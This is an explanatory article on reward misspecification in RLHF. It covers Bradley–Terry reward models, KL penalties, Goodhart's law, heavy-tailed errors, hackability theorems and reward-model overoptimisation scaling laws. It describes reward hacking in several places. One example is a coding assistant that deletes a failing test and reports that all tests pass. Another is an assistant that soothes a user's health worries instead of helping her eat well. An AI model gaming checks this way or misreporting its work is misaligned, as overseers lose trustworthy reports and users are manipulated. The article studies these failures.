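# Reward misspecification: fixed learned reward models and changing, partly observable human preferences

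## How a reward model is learned, and what it assumes

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward on which an AI system trains and what the people concerned want from it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so mistakes in the reward become mistakes in behaviour. In some domains the right reward is easy to write down. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where a score of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures the player's goal. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, so developers of language models use a reward model, which is a function that learns to score outputs from people's judgements of which outputs are better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to these comparisons, then trains a system to score well on it.

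The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions or outputs. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A possible policy is "on below 70°F, off otherwise". The states, actions and reward, together with a rule for how the room warms and cools, form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions under a reward. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The decision-maker observes the full state in an MDP, but in a partially observable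 MDP (POMDP) it observes only part and has to infer the rest, as a thermostat would if its sensor were in the hallway.

The true reward is a function that represents what the people concerned want, and nobody observes it directly. The proxy reward is the reward a system trains on instead, and a reward model is one kind of proxy.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. They wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players without giving them a score. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, or marked them as equal or impossible to compare. A neural network learned to predict those answers, the policy trained on the network's predictions, and the person then judged clips of the policy's newer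 behaviour. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 judgements, less than an hour of human work. The team asked for comparisons because people found them much easier to give consistently than absolute scores.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They first trained it to imitate human-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine answers per prompt for some 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs and used its scores to train the language model on a further 31,000 prompts. The episode ends once a response is scored, so the MDP has a single step, with the prompt as the state and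 the whole response as the action. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Both teams fitted their reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

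The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. With no gap, the formula predicts an even split. With a gap of 1, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), so the person should choose the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time; a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Comparisons therefore determine only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. A high score means that an output beats its alternatives, but the output may still be bad if people were choosing among bad answers.

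To fit the scores, developers penalise the reward model for each human choice that it thought unlikely. Write σ for the function that turns a score gap into a probability, as above. For a prompt x with one chosen and one rejected answer, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all recorded choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word.

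The policy then trains to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is the policy's output for prompt x, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β is a number that the developers choose. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. To estimate it, one samples outputs from π, takes for each the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under π and its probability under π₀, and averages. The result is zero when the policies agree and large when π often produces things that π₀ almost never did. If π₀ chose between two answers at even odds, a policy that splits them 90 to 10 has a KL divergence of 0.37 from it, and a policy that always gives the same answer has one of 0.69.

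Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty against overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Most of their comparisons concerned answers from policies close to the starting one, so there is less reason to trust the reward model's scores on answers far from those. In the exact solution to the objective, which Liu and colleagues set out, the best policy's probability for each output is its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers start at even odds and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer ends up with 73% of the probability when β is 1, and over 99% when β is 0.2. These figures are the same whether that answer is better or the reward model overrated it, so a KL penalty can limit the damage from a faulty reward model but cannot single out its errors.

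According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, though RLHF has become one stage of training among several. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can verify, but they still use reward models where quality depends on human judgement.

### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

A misspecified reward measures the wrong things, so a policy can earn it in full and still fail the people it serves. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that the true reward does not favour. But a system can also go wrong under a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which a system learns a goal that happens to fit the training situations, then competently pursues it in new ones where it no longer fits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives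 the example of a game-playing agent that receives reward if and only if it collects a coin. Because collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level went together during training, the agent learned to head for the end of the level. Repairing the reward would not have prevented this, since the reward was already correct.

The two faults can occur together, and learned rewards make them harder to distinguish because a reward model is also a trained system that can generalise badly. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, a short workshop survey, lists this "reward misgeneralization" separately from model misspecification and ambiguous preferences. Christiano and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. As the policy's behaviour changed, the reward model captured only part of the true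 reward. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced endless identical rallies. For the policy, this is misspecification, because it was trained on the wrong reward.

### Four assumptions

The procedure assumes that one reward function serves everyone, that the function does not change, that choices reveal it, and that the judge sees what matters. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, makes the same assumptions because it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

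In its plain form, that formula contains a single r for all annotators. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The 73% in the worked example above matches this only by coincidence, since it is the chance that one person picks the higher-scoring answer, and two such people would agree with each other only 61% of the time. If every pair of answers had the same score gap, people who shared a reward function and each picked the better answer about 84% of the time would agree 73% of the time. Careful people with different tastes could also agree that often, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether the contractors shared a reward function. A second test is more informative. The team split its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices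 of people they had not learned from, against 72.4% for people they had. This small drop suggests that the contractors' preferences had a good deal in common. But one company had hired them all and written their instructions, and they were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers themselves describe the result as alignment to a specific group, not to human values at large.

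The static-preference assumption is that one unchanging reward function describes what a person wants. Lambert traces it to the origins of reinforcement learning in control problems, where the reward is a fixed fact about the task, and objects that human preferences "constantly drift". A labeller's standards may shift even within one sitting, over a long run of examples, yet the loss treats every judgement as independent. Refitting the reward model during training, as Christiano's team did, does not by itself remove the assumption. Their reward estimate changed because it was getting closer to a target they assumed was fixed.

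Bradley–Terry assumes that choices reveal the reward with some error, which is common when two outputs are nearly equal and rare when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought this was too optimistic and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however wide the gap. That accounts for carelessness but not for errors that all lean the same way. If labellers tend to favour a supportive or confident tone over accuracy, which Lambert gives as one source of flattery in chatbots, the loss doesn't distinguish this from a real preference, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores to outputs with that tone.

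The assumption that the judge sees what matters was doubtful even in early systems. On the Atari game Qbert, the 2017 system failed to clear the first level with human feedback. Its developers thought this might be because short clips of the game are hard to follow. OpenAI's contractors judged answers to prompts that, for the most part, they had not written, and they could not see where an answer would end up.

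Writers call both of the last two difficulties partial observability, but a different party lacks information in each. In one sense, the system cannot see the person's preference. Liu and colleagues use the phrase this way when they call human feedback "partial observations" of an underlying utility function. In POMDP terms, the person's reward is a hidden part of the state, and the system has to infer it from what the person does. In the other sense, the person cannot see everything the system did, as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass, and the judge reads only the report. More comparisons help when the preference is hidden from the system, since each one narrows down what the reward could be. But if the deletion is hidden from the judges, adding more judges who read the same report would only repeat the mistake and increase confidence in it. Van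 Roy adds that the person may track the situation in different terms from the system, which would then have to learn which features the person is judging as well as how the person judges them.

### Two diagnoses

When a system trained this way behaves badly, one explanation is that its reward model inaccurately represents a fixed set of preferences. Van Roy argues this, using the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. Midas's preferences never changed, but he stated them badly. On this view, the task is to capture preferences more accurately, through more informative comparisons, more realistic models of how people choose, more cautious optimisation of uncertain scores, and systems that ask again before doing something drastic.

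The other diagnosis is that the person has no fixed reward function to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. A reward model fitted to her earlier preferences is wrong about her later ones, and vice versa. More data about either will not settle which should count. The problem is worse if the assistant helped cause the change. An assistant trained on Alice's future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health because that is easier than keeping her eating well, and she may end up truly satisfied. To model such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP so that the person's reward function can change and the system can affect the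 change.

Defenders of a fixed target can include Alice's state of mind in the state, so that a single function favors healthy food when she is worried and fast food when she is not. Carroll and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the enlarged function records how Alice would judge a meal in each frame of mind, but not whether it was acceptable to shift her from one to the other. The reply does have force over short spans. While someone waits for an answer to a coding question, their preferences probably change very little, and errors in the learned copy of those preferences are the likelier problem. The disagreement matters more for systems that deal with the same person for months. If the problem is errors in the copy, a good enough reward model would close the gap between what the system does and what the person wants. If the problem is that preferences change, a gap would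 remain even with a perfect copy of what the person wanted on any given day.

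## Why optimising an approximate reward departs from the true one

Suppose the first diagnosis is right, so the true reward is fixed and the proxy is a slightly inaccurate copy of it. The proxy's small errors would do little damage if outputs were picked at random. But training favours the outputs that score highest, and an output can score high because it is good or because its proxy score is too high. Searching more outputs gives training more chances to find ones whose scores are too high.

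In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy, where a pattern seen in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, choosing by a noisy measure also selects for the noise. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn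 to score longer answers higher, but padding an answer makes it no more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends, as when people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Most of the mathematics concerns the regressional and extremal kinds.

### Selection on error

Write V for the true reward of an output, X for the proxy's error, and U = V + X for the proxy reward. Let V and X be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, so that an average output is worth 0. Now generate 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest U. On average it will score about 3.5 but be worth only about 1.8. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of U is √2, which gives the 3.5. V and X vary equally, so on average each supplies half of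 a high score. More generally,

average V when U = u is u × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]

A judge who could see V directly would pick an output worth 2.5, so the noise lowers the value of the chosen output by about 0.7, to 1.8, which is still much better than 0. With 10,000 outputs, the highest-scoring one scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. The gap between score and worth is wider, but this isn't overoptimisation because the true reward is still rising.

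*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Here, the correction halves every score, so the winner stays the same. When some scores are noisier than others, the correction can change the winner. For example, an output that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected worth of 1.5, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected worth of 1.6.

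The errors need not be independent for this to work. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case where V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. When a is larger than b, they show that outputs scoring above a high threshold m have an average true reward of about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance between the proxy and the true reward. It is positive here, so raising the threshold always increases the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. The correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected outputs shrinks towards zero, but the true reward still grows without limit.

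### When large errors are not rare enough

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as with financial returns. Suppose V is still standard normal, but X exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. Outputs that score above 3 are then worth about 0.8 on average, those above 10 about 0.2, and those above 100 about 0.02. If the errors were standard normal, outputs that score above 10 would be worth more than 5 on average. With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 100 is almost no evidence about V, because it is much more likely to come from an extremely large error than from an extremely good output.

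*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about selecting outputs whose approximate reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected outputs falls back to the average without selection as the threshold rises. The paper's term for this is "catastrophic", because in the limit optimisation yields no gain in true reward. If instead the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

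They also prove that a KL penalty need not help. Suppose a starting policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and we alter the policy so that outputs scoring above t have a combined probability of 10/t, leaving it otherwise the same. Outputs in that tail score 2t on average, so the change adds about 20 to the average proxy reward for any large t. The KL divergence is roughly (10/t) × log(10t), which is about 0.08 at t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. A large enough t therefore makes the penalty as small as we like while keeping the whole gain. With an exponential tail, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 however large t was.

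Raising the proxy reward in this way barely changes the true reward if the true reward has a light tail, because a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting one must then have almost the same average true reward. A policy can therefore have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL penalty, with almost no improvement in true reward. This part of the argument holds even if the proxy's error is not independent of the true reward. It also applies to language models, because their reward depends only on the finished text.

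The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, and that the true reward might then rise too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a set level. Under such a cap, the easiest way to gain more proxy reward may be to make the rare overrated outputs more extreme and let ordinary quality fall.

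Developers could also remove the heavy tail by putting an upper limit on the reward, but a trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) change the penalty instead. They replace KL with Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio rather than its logarithm and therefore penalises making rare outputs common much more heavily. In the example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence stays near 4.6 however large t is. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a family of heavy tails somewhat thinner than the one in the example. In their experiments, the Rényi penalty also kept the proxy reward closer than KL did to the reward from another model, which stood in for the true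 reward.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether scores from two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. The team then searched for sequences that Starling would score very highly and found some, but Llama would almost never have generated them. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

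Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. No search could cover more than a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are small by current standards. On this evidence, heavy tails are a poor explanation for the failures of present reward models, but they could matter for other kinds of reward, such as profits.

### Right almost everywhere

A proxy can also fail without any heavy tail, if its worst mistakes are on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs:

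| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the starting policy, the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.88, because C rarely appears. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. As β falls from a very high value to about 0.035, the average true reward rises from 0.74 to 0.86, mainly because A displaces B. With weaker penalties, C begins to displace A. The average falls to 0.55 at β = 0.005, and to 0.4 with no penalty, when the policy always chooses C. The proxy reward rises throughout, so the fall in true reward is an example of overoptimisation.

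A single error in a proxy reward can be very hard to notice when there are many possible states. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an AI system that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1 is right in three cases out of four, yet a strong enough optimiser of that proxy will choose the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so a proxy could be right on 99.9% of them and still rank a crash highest. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a test of average accuracy excludes every such proxy only if it requires complete agreement. If people rate many states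 as perfect, the test can accept a lower accuracy, because a misleading proxy must then rank a worse state above all the perfect ones.

This result also shows only what could happen. A disastrous proxy can pass the accuracy test, but the proof does not show that a trained reward model is likely to be one. In the theoretical model, the optimiser can reach every state, whereas a real system may be unable to produce the outcome that its proxy overrates most.

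### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy reward can be wrong because it leaves out things people value, since nobody can list everything they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that people value, such as a social network's advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources. A person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot continually changes the world to increase that proxy.

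The robot has no reason to preserve attributes omitted from its reward. If the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute a little further to raise an included one.

In the social network example, the true reward is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the network starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The robot maximises a proxy, revenue plus engagement quality. At first this also raises the true reward, because a small loss of diversity allows a much larger gain in revenue. The true reward peaks at 20, when all four attributes reach 5. But the proxy can still increase, so the robot continues until revenue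 and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. The true reward is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1.

In this version the loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any such proxy eventually pushes the true reward below any given level if two conditions hold. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. Unlike the railway result, this one applies to every incomplete proxy in the model and to every method that fully optimises it.

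They also prove that two changes can help. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its current level. The person can then use a proxy that equals the true reward in every state the robot may visit, so increasing the proxy also increases the true reward. This is hard to do because the robot must avoid changing many attributes that nobody has specified.

The other change is to let the person revise the proxy regularly. This offers no guarantee by itself, since a robot could destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue before the next revision, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that any resources the robot takes from one attribute go to another. The person lists the attributes where an extra unit of resources currently does the most good, then updates the list as conditions change. In the social network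 example, that means starting with revenue and engagement quality and stopping when all four attributes reach 5. Each round improves the outcome as long as the robot moves slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't interfere with the revisions. Combining the two changes leads to the best possible state. However, the person must know which attributes matter most at each point, and this is much of what makes a reward difficult to specify.

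This account may fit a reward model less well than a news feed. A news feed has a limited number of slots, so gains in one attribute often come at the expense of another, whereas accuracy and politeness hardly compete in a single answer. Reward models also learn from overall judgements, so they may respond to everything people care about, but in a simplified way. Neth (2026), whose review Cross and colleagues discuss, makes this objection and argues that such proxies should be studied too. Cross and colleagues reply with a model in which the proxy responds to every attribute, and they identify conditions under which optimising it can still be catastrophic. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as compression. A reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score,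 and the fabricated one may be easier to produce.

### When is a proxy completely safe?

A developer might hope to find simplified rewards that can never lead training astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this hope precise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

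J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and an unhackable pair if no such change exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always makes a definite choice of rooms, but hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen, with certainty, scores 0 and is worth 1. The proxy therefore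 favours the first option, while the owner prefers the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP where all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) are available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or at least one is the same for all policies. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The average total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it increases steadily in one direction, like height on a tilted plane. The stochastic policies fill a solid region, so if two rewards increase in different directions, there is always a small step from a point inside the region that raises one reward and lowers the other.

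The problem remains even among policies that already do well on the proxy, because they too fill a region without gaps. A finite set of policies does have gaps, and if it contains at least two different patterns of behaviour, there is always a non-constant, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

The definition ignores how much true reward could be lost. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward count as a hackable pair, even though a robot that maximises the proxy will clean the whole house. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive for a similar reason, since hardly any proxy other than a rescaled true reward can qualify as unhackable. The theorem still rules out a guarantee that every improvement in the proxy is harmless. Estimating the harm requires knowing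 how far apart the two rewards are and which policies training passes through.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) describes training geometrically. The possible policies form a region with flat sides, and each reward is an arrow pointing in the direction in which it increases fastest. The angle between the proxy reward's arrow and the true reward's arrow measures how much the two rewards disagree. At zero degrees they rank all policies identically, and below 90 degrees a step along the proxy's arrow also raises the true reward.

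The region is like a room seen from above. The true reward increases towards the east, and the proxy increases in a direction 60 degrees north of east. In the middle of the room, each step in the proxy's direction gains 1 unit of proxy reward and 0.5 units of true reward. The policy then reaches a wall that is perpendicular to a line pointing 30 degrees north of east, halfway between the two reward directions. It can now only slide along the wall, and the proxy increases along the wall in the direction 30 degrees west of north. Each step that way gains 0.5 units of proxy reward and loses 0.5 units of true reward. The two rewards are the same as before, but the wall blocks every direction that would increase both.

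Not every wall has this effect, and it becomes less likely as the angle between the rewards gets smaller. The gain in proxy reward per step also shrinks as training proceeds from wall to wall, which suggests a rule for when to stop. If the developers are confident that the angle is at most θ, they should stop when

proxy reward gained per unit of distance < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's arrow

While the gain is above this limit, every reward within θ of the proxy still increases, but below it at least one of them would fall. In the example, θ is 60 degrees and the arrow has length 1, so the limit is 0.87. Steps in the middle of the room gain 1 and steps along the wall gain only 0.5, so training stops at the wall.

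To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with random true rewards. They made proxies of varying quality by blending each true reward with another random one. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule guards against the worst reward within the angle, even when most of the others would have kept rising. The rule also needs a reliable limit for the angle, which is hard to get when the true reward is in people's heads.

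The 19.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often reward models fail in practice, since it depends on how the team chose its environments and random rewards. The experiments do show that the true reward can rise and then fall in quite ordinary problems, though most of the imperfect proxies in this sample caused no drop.

### How much the theorems prove

Several of these results show only that a bad case exists. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A pair of rewards counts as hackable if a dishwashing robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change, but a robot in training is very unlikely to discover how to do that. The result on omitted features is stronger because it covers every incomplete proxy, but it describes the outcome of optimising until the proxy can rise no further. In the social network example, stopping the robot halfway would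 have been a clear success.

How far one can safely optimise a proxy depends heavily on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective one can be before the proxy stops being informative among the selected options. If a proxy has a 0.99 correlation with the true reward, and its errors are independent of that reward and follow a power law, like the 1/x² errors above, then choosing anything narrower than the top 14% may be counterproductive. With normal errors and the same correlation, the paper's formula gives a limit of about one in fifty billion. So two proxies can look equally good on ordinary outputs but differ enormously in how far one can safely optimise them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a very crude proxy can improve on the present state of affairs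 if the system's capabilities are limited enough.

A weakness of the more reassuring theorems is that most assume errors are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested. If the errors were independent, this should have ruled out overoptimisation, yet experiments with learned reward models do find it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, and they give an example to show how little dependence is needed. In the example, the true reward is standard normal, and the proxy is exactly right about outputs worth more than 1 or less than −1. For outputs in between, the proxy equals the true reward plus a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, because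 the proxy never overrates excellent outputs. As selection gets stronger, the average true reward therefore levels off. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, although a direct calculation gives 1.

When the error depends more strongly on the true reward, optimising the proxy can lower the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a family of cases in which large errors occur mainly where the true reward is low. As the proxy rises, the average true reward falls from 1 towards its minimum of 0. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what the results for independent errors suggest.

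A reward model could easily have errors of this sort. If it gives higher scores for a confident tone, a policy can gain reward most readily by sounding sure on questions it can't answer, where doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. A test on the starting policy's answers would barely detect the problem if that policy seldom sounded sure on such questions. To find the problem, developers would have to train a policy against the reward model and then judge its answers some other way.

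## How much optimisation a reward model can bear

The theorems do not establish how soon a real reward model fails once a policy trains on it. Measuring this requires optimising hard against the reward model while tracking the true reward, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, a large model that stands in for the true reward. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model. It can also score any output without human judgements, so researchers can track the true reward throughout optimisation. Many later measurements of overoptimisation use the same design.

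### The gold-model experiment

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had built from human rankings. For each prompt, a language model wrote two answers, and the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

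They then optimised each proxy by two methods, using a policy of 1.2 billion parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy's own parameters never change. In reinforcement learning the parameters do change, and here they did so without any KL penalty. KL divergence measures the optimisation effort in both cases. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

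KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and shift the gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0. Two formulas then fit the measurements:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b differ from proxy to proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Under best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

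Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so the formulas summarise the data but don't explain it. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The team settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is a harder test than fitting results already seen.

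Larger proxies could be optimised further before the true reward peaked. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of a fitted every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest fall in b raises it substantially. If a/b rises from 3 to 3.5, for example, the divergence grows by a factor of 2.7. More training data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the team found no equally simple formula for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

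Two other results were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one, so it had less to gain from optimisation, but it didn't exploit the proxy any faster, since its true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning only made training stop earlier, and didn't raise the true reward at any given KL divergence. The team warns that the penalty result may depend on the training settings. It also tested only two sizes of policy, neither capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy.

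The formulas also suggest that developers can increase the final true reward by collecting fresh comparisons and refitting the reward model as training proceeds. If k rounds of refitting split the distance d equally, and a and b stay the same in each round, the final true reward is b × d × log k higher than with a single round. Refitting therefore counteracts the loss from b but does not change a. Gao and colleagues interpret a as mostly regressional Goodhart, or selection on noise, and b as mostly extremal Goodhart, or failure on unusual outputs.

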